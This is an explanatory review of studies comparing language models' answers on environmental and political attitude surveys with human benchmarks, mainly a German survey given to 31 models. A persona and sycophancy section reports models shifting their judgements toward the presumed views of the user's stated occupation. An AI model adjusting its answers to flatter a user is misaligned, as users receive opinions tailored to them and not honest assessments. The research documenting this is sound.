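# Political and environmental attitude biases in language models compared with human surveys

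## How a model's answers are compared with a survey

Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the same questions that pollsters ask people about climate policy, taxes, guns or abortion, and compared the answers. Many models give greener and more left-wing answers than the average respondent. Some researchers attribute this to a stable bias in the models, some to the test itself, and some to the models' better knowledge of the science. Others see a narrower pattern.

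A skew is a difference in a stated direction between a model's answers and those of a named human group. Calling a difference a skew does not imply that either the model or the group is right. A left lean is a skew toward answers more common among left-wing voters or parties. Whether a study finds a skew, and how large it is, depends a good deal on how the researchers asked the questions and counted the answers.

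### How a model comes to give an answer

A user or developer gives a language model a prompt, which consists of the question and any instructions that come with it. The model returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests on models, distinguishes two ways of picking. Always taking the most probable token gives the same reply to the same prompt. Drawing at random, in proportion to the probabilities, gives replies that vary, and a setting called the temperature controls how much.

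The probabilities come from training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage of training one family of models. In pretraining, each model learned to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, scientific papers and other documents. Two shorter stages added mathematics, code and long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to follow requests, often with the help of human ratings. The Olmo 3 models first imitated sample answers, then learned from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then practised on tasks where their answers were scored.

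Many developers score answers with a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences. In the standard theory, tuning multiplies the model's old probability for each answer by an exponential of the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. An answer that was very rare after pretraining therefore stays rare unless its score is very high, so both pretraining and tuning affect what the user reads.

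A reward model is usually built from an ordinary language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. One prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word. A Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The test covered words for personal and moral values and no policy questions, so it does not explain any political skew, but it does mean that the underlying language model is a possible source of one, along with the human raters.

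### What "attitude" means here

In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) follow social science in defining an attitude as a lasting orientation toward some object and an opinion as its visible expression. Pollsters cannot observe attitudes, so they infer them from people's answers to fixed statements. One statement in Germany's official environmental awareness survey, for example, says that it worries the respondent to think what environment people are leaving to future generations. Pollsters use several statements on each subject because the wording of any single one may affect the answers, and they choose or weight their sample to resemble the population. Researchers then compare a model's answers with the survey results, which they call the human benchmark. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026)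 gave the German survey to 31 models and used the answers of 2,552 adults as the benchmark.

When applied to a model, "attitude" means a pattern in its outputs. Ye and colleagues define what these tests measure as systematic response patterns and attribute no subjective experience to the models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use "LM opinions" as shorthand and add in a footnote that they take these to reflect the people involved in the design. The comparison doesn't require a model to hold beliefs, and a reader can get greener advice from one chatbot than from another whether or not either holds any.

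Still, the survey method fits a model imperfectly. In a poll, thousands of people answer once each and the spread of answers shows how much they disagree, whereas a model is one system that can answer thousands of times, and the spread reflects the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Some researchers treat a model as a single respondent and others treat it as a small population. Comparing the two spreads makes sense only if the model is treated as a population. Psychologists also assume that a person's traits are fairly stable, so they attribute erratic results to the questionnaire. Ye and colleagues point out that when a model is the respondent, both it and the questionnaire may be unstable.

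### From survey item to recorded answer

To compare a model with a survey, researchers first choose the questions. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, so they had the US public's answers to every question. Many other studies use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with no neutral option, which places respondents on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian axes. The quiz comes with no population survey, so a model's position on those axes is not enough to establish that its answers are skewed relative to a population's.

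The researchers then settle on a prompt, and small choices in its wording matter. Kunkel and colleagues told each model to judge statements by the best information available, mentioned that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city, and required a single number with no explanation. The first instruction encourages a factual judgement, whereas a person who ticks "it worries me" is reporting a feeling.

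Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, measured how far wording alone can move a result. When they changed the question from how GPT-3.5 "perceives" a proposition to a request for its opinion, the model's position moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the quiz makers' 2020 placements. The model still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, which is a good reason to trust the direction of a reported lean more than its size.

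Methods differ most in how they collect the answers. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, groups these methods into three types: reading token probabilities, restricting the reply to the listed options, and letting the model write freely and then classifying the text.

Forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one listed option without explanation, belongs to the second family and is the most common method. Of the 12 Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, ten used it. They then showed the options to ten models from 2023 without requiring a choice. The two GPT-4 versions never picked an option, and even the model that picked most often didn't do so on about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion and 63 argued both sides. So forced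 choice can make a model take a side when it otherwise would not. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the fixed format because its design runs to millions of responses, too many for long free text. A fixed format also matches the human survey, where respondents had to tick a box.

Asking a model a forced-choice question once yields one answer. To get a distribution, researchers can ask the question repeatedly at a temperature above zero and count the answers. They can also calculate the distribution from the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token, ignoring all other tokens and rescaling the rest to total 100 percent. Santurkar and colleagues used this second method, which needs only one query per question.

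The shortcut of taking the most probable letter as a model's answer can give a different result from the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two and found that they differed in 66 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13 percent for the largest. A reply may open with "Sure" or turn into a refusal, and the letter probabilities then have little to do with it. These models are old, but much of the early evidence on political skew relies on this technique.

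A fourth way is to ask the model to write out the percentage of people who would choose each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with the alternatives when models had to reproduce the views of groups such as Democrats or women. The paper measured error as total variation, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. GPT-4's written percentages were off by 0.23 on average. Its token probabilities were off by 0.55, which was worse than the 0.36 error from splitting answers equally across all options.

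Written percentages, however, measure the information a model has about a group. To study how a model responds to users, researchers need the answers it would actually give, which can be different. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict the opinions of national populations on the World Values Survey. On 37 percent of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one the model would have chosen when answering as a member of that group.

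The last step is coding, which converts replies into numbers. Some statements are worded in the opposite direction from the rest, such as the German item that "many things about the consequences of climate change are greatly exaggerated", and the researcher has to reverse their scale before averaging. Free-text replies have to be sorted by a classifier. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand to train one, and it reached 99 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for a simple search for the option's wording. Researchers also have to decide how to treat refusals. Santurkar and colleagues left them out of the distribution and compared refusal rates separately, while Wang and colleagues counted refusal as an answer. Kunkel and colleagues excluded some models altogether, five because they failed simple factual checks, such as whether Paris is in Spain, and three because their answers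 changed with the order of the options.

### Default answers and simulated respondents

Researchers give models survey questions for two purposes, which readers often confuse. One is to measure a model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt doesn't specify who it is or who is asking. The other is to simulate respondents by instructing the model to answer as a person of a given age, sex, race, ideology and so on. Market researchers and social scientists want to use simulated respondents as a cheap substitute for a survey panel.

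A model's default answers and its simulations of a group are judged by different standards. A default answer on a carbon tax isn't correct just because it matches the public's, and Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating their scores as a target to maximise. When a model simulates a Republican, the correct answer is what Republicans told the pollster. Results on one task are weak evidence about the other, because a model that leans strongly left by default might still portray Republicans accurately on request, and a model with no lean might caricature them.

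Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods of collecting answers from language models. They gave ten models descriptions of real participants in US and German surveys, generated 32 million simulated answers, and checked these against what the participants had said. Restricting the reply to the listed options worked best overall, and methods based on token probabilities did poorly. The researchers add that nobody has yet shown that this ranking holds for studies of a model's own answers.

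In practice a default is never quite free of context, as the two-person household in the German prompt shows. Researchers also add context on purpose to see how the answers change. One way is a persona prompt, an instruction that gives the model a role. For example, one prompt from Kunkel and colleagues puts "You are the CFO of a large corporation" before the survey item. If the answer then shifts, the model is doing what the researchers asked.

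Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user seems to believe or want. To test for it, the same researchers changed the sentence to "I am the CFO of a large corporation", which describes the user and doesn't instruct the model to adopt the role. If the model's agreement with a statement about climate change still falls, the model has adjusted its answer to the presumed views of a CFO.

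### Measuring the distance

Suppose a pollster asks how much people agree that the government should do more to protect the climate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the invented figures below, Model A mostly agrees, Model B always picks the midpoint, and the model in the last column spreads its answers evenly over the options.

| | Public | Model A | Model B | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
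| 1 Strongly disagree | 10% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 Disagree | 15% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 Neither | 25% | 5% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 Agree | 30% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 Strongly agree | 20% | 35% | 0% | 20% |
| Mean | 3.35 | 4.30 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Mean difference from public | | +0.95 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Wasserstein distance | | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Normalised (divided by 4) | | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

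The mean difference is the model's average answer minus the public's. Its sign shows the direction of the skew. Model A's answers are almost a full point greener than the public's on average, and Model B's are slightly less green.

The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving one percent of the answers by one step counts as 0.01. It equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, counted from the bottom of the scale. Among the public, 10 percent chose option 1, 25 percent chose 1 or 2, 50 percent chose 3 or lower, and 80 percent chose 4 or lower. Model A's running totals are 0, 0, 5 and 65 percent, so the gaps are 10, 25, 45 and 15 points, which sum to 0.95. Model B's running totals are 0, 0, 100 and 100 percent, so the gaps are 10, 25, 50 and 20 points, which sum to 1.05. Dividing the distance by the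 number of options minus one, here 4, puts it between 0 and 1 whatever the length of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this normalised distance from 1 and average over questions, so a higher score means a closer match.

Model B is thus closer to the public than Model A in its mean, but further away in its distribution. Model A's distance equals its mean difference because matching its distribution only requires moving some of the public's answers up the scale. Matching Model B's requires moving half the respondents down and a quarter up, and these movements largely cancel in the mean. A study that reports only a distance can therefore show that a model matches the public poorly, but not that it leans in a particular direction.

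The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the public's answers with the model's without regard to the order of the options. The calculation first averages the two distributions. For each option, it divides the public's share by the average share, takes the base-2 logarithm, and multiplies the result by the public's share. It adds up these products over all the options, does the same with the model's shares, and takes the square root of the mean of the two sums. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. *AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare eight models with the results of a United Nations climate survey.

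The distance measure that suits a survey question depends on whether the answer options are ordered, as they are on a scale of agreement. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this with a four-point item. If every person answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer than one that always picks "not at all". The Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 for both models, while the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.33 for the first and 1 for the second. The Wasserstein distance loses this advantage when the options are unordered, as in a question about which party to vote for.

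In the last column of the table, an even spread beats both models by a wide margin on both measures because the public is divided, even though an even spread contains no information about the public. Liu and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages that Olmo 3.1, a later release in the family described above, wrote down with no country in the prompt. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers on that survey are spread almost evenly, and the model's written percentages also tend to be flat. Liu and colleagues do not rule out that the agreement is real, but the score cannot show that it is. Meister and colleagues guard against this problem by reporting the error of an even spread beside the models' errors. A closeness score is hard to interpret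 without that figure.

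## The view that models are greener than the public

Some researchers argue that language models, when asked to rate survey statements about the environment without being assigned a role, usually express more environmental concern than the average person. Researchers reported pro-environmental answers from ChatGPT as early as 2023, but the best evidence is a study published in June 2026, in which Kunkel and colleagues tested 31 models from the United States, China, Germany and France on the German environmental awareness survey.

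### What the German survey measures

The German Environment Agency's *Environmental Awareness in Germany 2024* (2025) describes the latest round of a survey that the agency and Germany's environment ministry have run every two years since 1996. The 2,552 respondents came from a random sample of the postal service's address pool and answered between September and November 2024, mainly online.

The survey's environmental affect index measures a person's emotional response to environmental problems, such as worry or anger. Its environmental cognition index measures how a person thinks about and judges environmental questions. The cognition index does not test factual knowledge, so someone who does not know how much greenhouse gas a kilo of beef causes can still get the top score.

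Seven statements measure affect, such as "It upsets me when environmentalists try to dictate how I should live my life." Ten cover cognition, such as "We should not consume more resources than can regenerate" and "We need more economic growth in the future, even if it harms the environment." Respondents choose one of four levels of agreement or "don't know". The pollsters convert the four levels to evenly spaced scores from 0 to 10, reverse the scores for the less green statements, and average the results.

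The German public is already fairly green on this scale. It averaged 6.5 on affect and 7.2 on cognition in 2024, and a person who mildly took the green side of every statement would score 6.7 on both. In the survey's scientific report, *Umweltbewusstseinsstudie 2024* (Frick, Fülling and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten respondents agreed that people should not use up resources faster than they regenerate, and only 28 percent wanted more growth at the environment's expense. On statements like these, a model can be greener than the public mainly by agreeing or disagreeing more strongly.

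Frick and colleagues also sorted the respondents into five types by their wider views on environmental policy.

| Attitude type | Share of public | Typical view | Affect | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 14% | Wants stricter policy and is ready to campaign for it | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Individually sustainable | 20% | Tries to live sustainably and favours regulation | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Ambivalent | 44% | Worries about the climate but fears the social cost of policy | 6.7 | 7.3 |
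| Populist opposition | 9% | Denies or plays down the crisis and rejects policy | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Neoliberal opposition | 14% | Finds fear of climate change exaggerated and puts economic freedom first | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole sample | | | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The German report prints the two columns of scores the other way round, apparently by mistake. The scores for the five types, weighted by their shares, average to the published figures for the whole sample only in the order shown here.

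### Thirty-one models on the same scale

Kunkel and colleagues, two of whom work at the environment agency, tested 17 proprietary models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They set the temperature to 0, so each model effectively gave one answer per statement. At a temperature of 0.1, the answers varied by about 5 percent on average.

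The eight models excluded for unreliable answers included three small Qwen2.5 models, Phi-3.5-mini, EuroLLM-22B and Mistral-7B. Excluding them was sensible but probably affected the count, because a model that picks options at random scores about 5 on both indices, which would put it below the public.

Of the remaining 31 models, 19 scored above the German average on both affect and cognition, four scored below it on both, and eight scored above it on one index and below it on the other. Among people, one would expect about as many to fall below both averages as above both, so a split of 19 to four is good evidence of a skew. However, the models are not independent of one another. Several belong to the same family, and Kunkel and colleagues suspect that developers' shared training practices make models from different companies more alike.

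Neither a model's size nor its country of origin explained its score. The closest thing to a pattern by developer was that both Grok models were among the six lowest. Several German "Sauerkraut" models differed noticeably from one another, although all were fine-tuned from Llama models. Kunkel and colleagues take this as a sign that the later stages of training can change a model's answers on the environment.

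Three Claude models and GPT-4.1 had very high cognition scores but rather low affect scores. This may be due to the wording of the affect statements, most of which are about whether something worries, angers or pleases the respondent. A model trained not to claim feelings may give a weaker answer to "it worries me" than to a statement about resources. If so, the affect index understates how green these models' answers are on other subjects.

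Every model was closer to the committed, individually sustainable and ambivalent types than to the two opposing ones. This gives the view only limited support, because those three types make up 78 percent of the public, and a model that matched the average German exactly would be closest to the ambivalent type. The absence of any model near the opposing types is more informative, since about seven of 31 Germans picked at random would belong to them. On this evidence, people who reject environmental policy would not find a chatbot that agrees with them by default, although they can find a party that does.

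### How large the skew is

Kunkel and colleagues warn that their chart may make modest differences look large, because all the models' scores lie between 6 and 10. They report that 22 of the 31 models fell within one standard deviation of the German average, and conclude that these models align with 68 percent of the population. That percentage is right for a single index with a bell-shaped distribution, but on a chart of two indices, an ellipse of one standard deviation contains only about 39 percent of people. The models are therefore more tightly bunched than the public, but most give answers within the ordinary range for Germans.

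For scale, German women scored 1.2 points higher than men on affect and 1.0 higher on cognition. Between 2018 and 2024 the German public's average fell by 0.7 on each index, so a model that answered like the average German of 2018 would count as greener than the public of 2024. Developers train models on text from many years, so some of the skew may reflect the public's earlier attitudes, though nobody has tested this.

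A model can score above the public on both indices with mostly mild answers. If it mildly took the green side of all 17 statements, it would score higher than the public on affect, and strong green answers to two of the cognition statements would put it above the public on cognition too. The count of 19 models is therefore better evidence for the direction of the skew than for its size.

Several features of the comparison make the skew look smaller than it is:

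- The sample leans green. People with low incomes and little schooling were under-represented even after weighting. Frick and colleagues ran a parallel survey of 1,047 people from an online panel that matched the population better, and 19 percent of them called environmental and climate protection unimportant, against 13 percent in the main survey.
- The survey's published cognition score uses only eight of the ten statements. It omits the one about reorganising the economy and the one that calls environmental protection a pretext for raising prices, with which three quarters of Germans agreed. Kunkel and colleagues describe their index as the average of the questions in the category, which suggests that they used all ten. Over all ten, the public's answers average about 6.7 and not 7.2, so the models may have faced a benchmark half a point too high.

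Other features make the gap look larger. The share of Germans who agree with the statement about environmentalists who dictate how to live rose from 37 percent in 2018 to 65 percent in 2024, and this statement lowers the public's affect score more than any other. People who agree are often thinking of their own car, heating or diet, none of which a model has. If a model answers "strongly disagree", that one answer puts its affect score about 0.9 points further above the public's, while mild disagreement adds nearly half a point.

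The wording of the prompt raises a similar doubt. The prompt asked for judgements by the "best information available" and placed the user in a large German city, and city dwellers score higher than other Germans on cognition. Kunkel and colleagues tested the effects of language, household size, option order and temperature, but they do not list the city as something they varied.

These errors are of similar size and bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the skew can't be estimated precisely. The safest reading is that most of the models are skewed by less than one standard deviation. That is roughly the difference found between groups of ordinary Germans, and much smaller than the difference between the public and committed environmentalists.

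### Recommended behaviour and prices

Models have no household behaviour to report, so Kunkel and colleagues turned the survey's questions about behaviour into requests for advice. The models rated statements such as "I should refrain from air travel" and gave figures for how far the user should drive each year or how much meat to eat each week. Kunkel and colleagues then used the environment agency's emission factors to calculate how much carbon dioxide the user would save by following the advice.

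All the models recommended changes that would cut emissions, with savings ranging from less than one tonne a year to about five. Models from the Gemini, Qwen and GPT families recommended the largest savings, while both Grok models were in the bottom third. Country of origin again made no visible difference, as each of the four countries had a model among the lowest four and another among the highest eight. Models with higher cognition scores tended to recommend larger savings, although DeepSeek-Chat and one Sauerkraut model scored high on cognition but recommended fairly small savings.

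The largest savings are hard to take literally. Frick and colleagues estimate that the average respondent causes five to six tonnes of emissions a year in total through driving, owning a car, flying, eating, heating and electricity, so someone with average emissions could hardly save five tonnes. Kunkel and colleagues point out that savings depend on the starting point. An electric car saves emissions if it replaces a petrol car that the owner had to replace anyway, but not if the owner used to cycle.

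There is also no direct human benchmark for the advice. The survey asked Germans what they do, whereas the models said what the user should do. Germans score much lower on behaviour, at 4.6, than on affect or cognition, so many of them would presumably give greener advice than they follow. A fair comparison would ask people what they would recommend to a stranger. The savings show that the models' advice is consistent with their answers to the statements, but not that it is greener than the advice a person would give.

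The models' answers about carbon prices give the view less support. Kunkel and colleagues asked the models what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what emitting one should cost. Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros, well below the environment agency's estimate of 300 euros for the climate damage from a tonne emitted in 2024. Eleven models gave figures of up to 100 euros, close to the average of 73 euros that companies paid in 2025 for a permit in the European Union's emissions trading system. These models may have been repeating a market price that is common in their training data. Most models also put the cost to society at or above the price they thought an emitter should pay.

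The same questions about nitrogen and phosphorus produced answers ranging from a few euros to thousands or more, while the agency's estimates are around 107,000 and 93,000 euros. When the researchers asked about investment to preserve ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions. Kunkel and colleagues suspect that the questions were badly posed or that the models handle large numbers poorly. They also found only a weak correlation between the prices and the other measures. The prices are too unstable to be evidence for or against the view that models are greener than the public. Even stable prices could not establish a skew without a survey of the public's own prices.

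### When the prompt names a role or a user

Kunkel and colleagues ran their persona and sycophancy tests on Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt gives an occupation to the model ("You are") in the persona tests and to the user ("I am") in the sycophancy tests. The six occupations were CFO, advocate at a social and environmental organisation, economically liberal politician, start-up founder, scientist and sustainability manager.

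The researchers treated each pair of affect and cognition scores as a point on a chart and measured the straight-line distance between points. In the table below, the "You are" and "I am" columns show how far, on average, the six occupations moved a model from its default answers. For the error column, the user expressed the views of one of the five German attitude types, for example that the ecological crisis is not "that dramatic", and the researchers measured how far the model's answers were from the scores of real Germans of that type. The last column compares the average positions under the "You are" and "I am" prompts.

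| Model | "You are" | "I am" | Error on attitude types | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.29 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.25 | 0.26 |

The average German man and woman are 1.6 points apart on the same chart. A user's mention of an occupation moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by more than this gap on average, and GPT-5.2 by about half of it. These distances do not show direction, but a plot of the individual roles does. Working for the social and environmental organisation raised both scores in all three models, and being an economically liberal politician tended to lower both. Scores for the CFO and the start-up founder were closer to the default, often a little below it.

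Because of these shifts, the default skew may not hold for every user. The 19 models that scored above the public did so when the user was an anonymous city dweller. At least in these three models, a sentence about the user's work can move the answers in either direction by as much as the skew itself.

A simple program that ignored the user and always returned the average German's scores would be off by about 1.9 points across the five attitude types, slightly less than the best of the three models. It is also unclear whether a low error is desirable here, because the user described their own views and then asked for a judgement, and the model had no instruction to answer on the user's behalf. A model that kept to its own answer would score badly on accuracy but well on resisting sycophancy.

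The results match the survey in one detail. When the user expressed the views of the populist opposition, the models' affect scores fell, but their cognition scores did not always fall too. Germans of this type also have low affect scores and almost average cognition scores. The models behaved similarly when the user expressed the views of the neoliberal opposition, but this does not match the survey, where Germans of that type score very low on both.

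### Beyond Germany

In the international surveys that Frick and colleagues reviewed, Germany ranks in the middle of the European Union for the importance people attach to the environment and climate, and above the global average. Researchers need benchmarks from other countries to find out whether the skew exists elsewhere.

The widest comparison is by Locatelli and colleagues, who used the Peoples' Climate Vote 2024, a United Nations survey. The survey included 73,765 telephone interviews in 77 countries, and the published data cover 72 of those countries. The eight models the researchers tested are older than most of those in the German study, and six are small. The researchers asked each model to answer with a single letter and calculated its answers from the token probabilities.

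They then used factor analysis to group questions whose answers rose and fell together across countries and models. One of the three resulting groups concerns future policy, such as whether the country should strengthen its climate commitments or teach more about climate change in schools. The other two concern present action and climate change in daily life. Lower scores in the table mean more concern.

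| Model | Future policy | Daily life | Present action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 4.77 | 5.87 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4o | 4.84 | 4.36 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.88 | 4.44 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.91 | 4.05 | 4.18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.99 | 6.03 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.06 | 5.19 | 3.99 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.38 | 6.36 | 6.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.12 | 8.53 | 7.10 |

The models' answers generally showed more concern about future policy and daily life than those of people in most countries. Llama 3.1 was the clear exception on daily life, where its answers showed less concern than those of people in most countries. Answers about present action varied widely between models, and several models were close to the human range.

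The questions explain much of this pattern. The present-action score depends mainly on how well "your country" and big businesses are addressing climate change. The prompt named no country, so the models had no specific one to assess, and a low rating of a government may reflect a wish for more climate policy or a general distrust of governments. Many of the daily-life questions ask about experiences a language model doesn't have, such as whether extreme weather affected the respondent's community that year or whether climate change influenced a big family decision. The questions on future policy don't have these problems, and the models answered them most consistently, with seven of the eight scoring within about 0.6 points of one another at the concerned end of the scale. This is the best evidence outside Germany that the skew is real.

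No model closely resembled any country. The median Jensen-Shannon distance from a model to its nearest country was 0.34, compared with 0.13 between similar countries. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 was notably far from Chinese respondents, and Locatelli and colleagues found no sign that the models as a group resembled Western or rich countries more than others. Some of the distance comes from the method, because models tend to put most of their probability on one option. This places them far from a divided public even when that option is the majority's answer.

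Locatelli and colleagues also told GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to answer as a typical citizen of each country. This often brought the models' answers closer to that country's, more so for GPT-4o than for Llama. It failed for Pakistan, and Llama's answers moved no closer to those of several countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

There are two further reasons for caution about the older models. All eight were more likely to choose an option whose wording was close in meaning to the question, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.54 in magnitude, so some of their apparent opinions may be responses to phrasing. Kunkel and colleagues also excluded Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, among others, as unreliable. They ran their checks in German, and the two models may have been more reliable in English, which Locatelli and colleagues used, but the scores of the larger models still deserve more weight.

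The gap can also be smaller when models are compared with a different public. *Can AI Be Environmentally Responsible?* (Qi, Fu, Tian and Sun, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Chinese respondents and, according to Kunkel and colleagues, found substantial alignment in the pro-environmental values the two expressed. This is compatible with the German result, because a model can give the same green answers in both comparisons and differ only from the less green public.

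*Is Chatgpt as Environmentally “Aware” as Humans?* (Kim, Wang and Anderies, 2025) compared models from several countries with a representative sample of 385 people in the United States on environmental knowledge, attitudes, behaviour and social norms. Kim and colleagues report significant gaps between models and people, which varied with the developer, its country and the language of training. Kunkel and colleagues found no such pattern by country. Kim and colleagues do not state in their conference abstract whether the models or the people were greener.

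Outside Germany, there is a human benchmark for prices. In a choice experiment, people choose between packages that combine an environmental benefit, such as more protected forest, with a cost, and economists infer from the choices how much people would pay for the benefit. *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* (Jaung) summarises a study that gave such choices from 21 countries to Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models placed a higher monetary value on nature than people had, and the gap was widest in Western countries. They put especially high values on benefits that nobody uses directly, such as the existence of a species or its survival for later generations. The method avoids the open-ended price questions that gave erratic results in the German study. Its weakness is that the models pay nothing for their choices, while the people in the experiments at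 least had their own budgets in mind.

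## The view that green answers are part of a general left lean

Some researchers treat a model's environmental answers as part of a broader political pattern. On this view, training has made left-wing answers more probable on most subjects, so a model supports higher taxes on flights for much the same reason that it supports limits on rent increases. If so, models should lean left on topics unrelated to the environment, and the models furthest to the left should tend to be the greenest. Researchers should also be able to find the part of training that produces both the left lean and the green answers.

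### The first comparisons

*The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 130 distinct political statements soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Of these, 38 came from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and 30 from the Dutch StemWijzer, which are voting advice applications that match voters with parties by comparing their answers on policy. The other 62 came from the Political Compass Test. The paper's total of 630 statements includes reworded, reordered and translated repeats.

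In Germany, ChatGPT's answers agreed most with the Greens (72.4 percent), followed by the Socialists (67.1 percent), and less with the conservatives (55.3 percent) and the nationalists (38.2 percent). In the Netherlands, they were closest to GroenLinks, the Dutch green party. They opposed a new nuclear power plant there, but also supported 40 percent social housing in new developments and disagreed that the rich pay too much tax.

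ChatGPT's distance from the right is more certain than its ranking of the parties on the left. When Hartmann and colleagues asked the German questions again, agreement with the Greens fell to 65.8 percent, and in three other repeats the Socialists tied with the Greens. The nationalists came last every time. Agreement with the Greens is also weak evidence of ChatGPT's views on the environment in particular, because the party's answers on refugees and headscarves count as much as its answer on the carbon price.

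The researchers also turned the agreement scores into vote shares by dividing each by the total, and found ChatGPT 13.7 points more favourable to the Socialists than German voters were. Most of this gap comes from the method, because a model that agreed equally with all six parties would give each 16.7 percent, about 11 points more than the Socialists' share of the vote.

A party's programme is a poor guide to public opinion. Santurkar and colleagues used OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions described earlier, to compare nine models with the US public and with 60 groups within it. On their closeness scale, where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711 with the same groups. It was clearly closer to the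 very liberal group, but further from both groups than davinci was. One reason for the lower scores is that it put nearly all its probability on a single option, giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

Later work has confirmed the direction of the lean more often than its size. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models the Political Compass Test and political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. None of the models clearly leaned right. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both tests but looked more extreme on the compass, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. An item's wording could also reverse the result. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer, but also that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing.

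### Newer models and newer tests

In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler, Schutera and colleagues repeated the German test with the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 election and seven openly available models. They placed the five main parties in parliament at equal steps from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, following the seating order. They gave each party seats in a hypothetical parliament in proportion to its agreement with the model, and used the average position of the seats as the model's score. All seven models scored left of centre. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were 9 percent of the way from the centre to the left end, those with 32 billion were 14 percent, and the largest were 22 percent.

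These percentages look small partly because even a firm left-winger agrees with right-wing parties on some statements. Exler and colleagues contrast them with the real parliament, which they place 37 percent to the right, but the seats that the parties won in 2025 give about 21 percent by the same formula. Either figure is hard to compare with the models' percentages, because a voter picks one party while the formula spreads a model's support over all five. The seating order also puts the Greens exactly in the middle, so agreeing with them adds nothing to a model's leftness score. The study is therefore better evidence about the general lean than about green answers.

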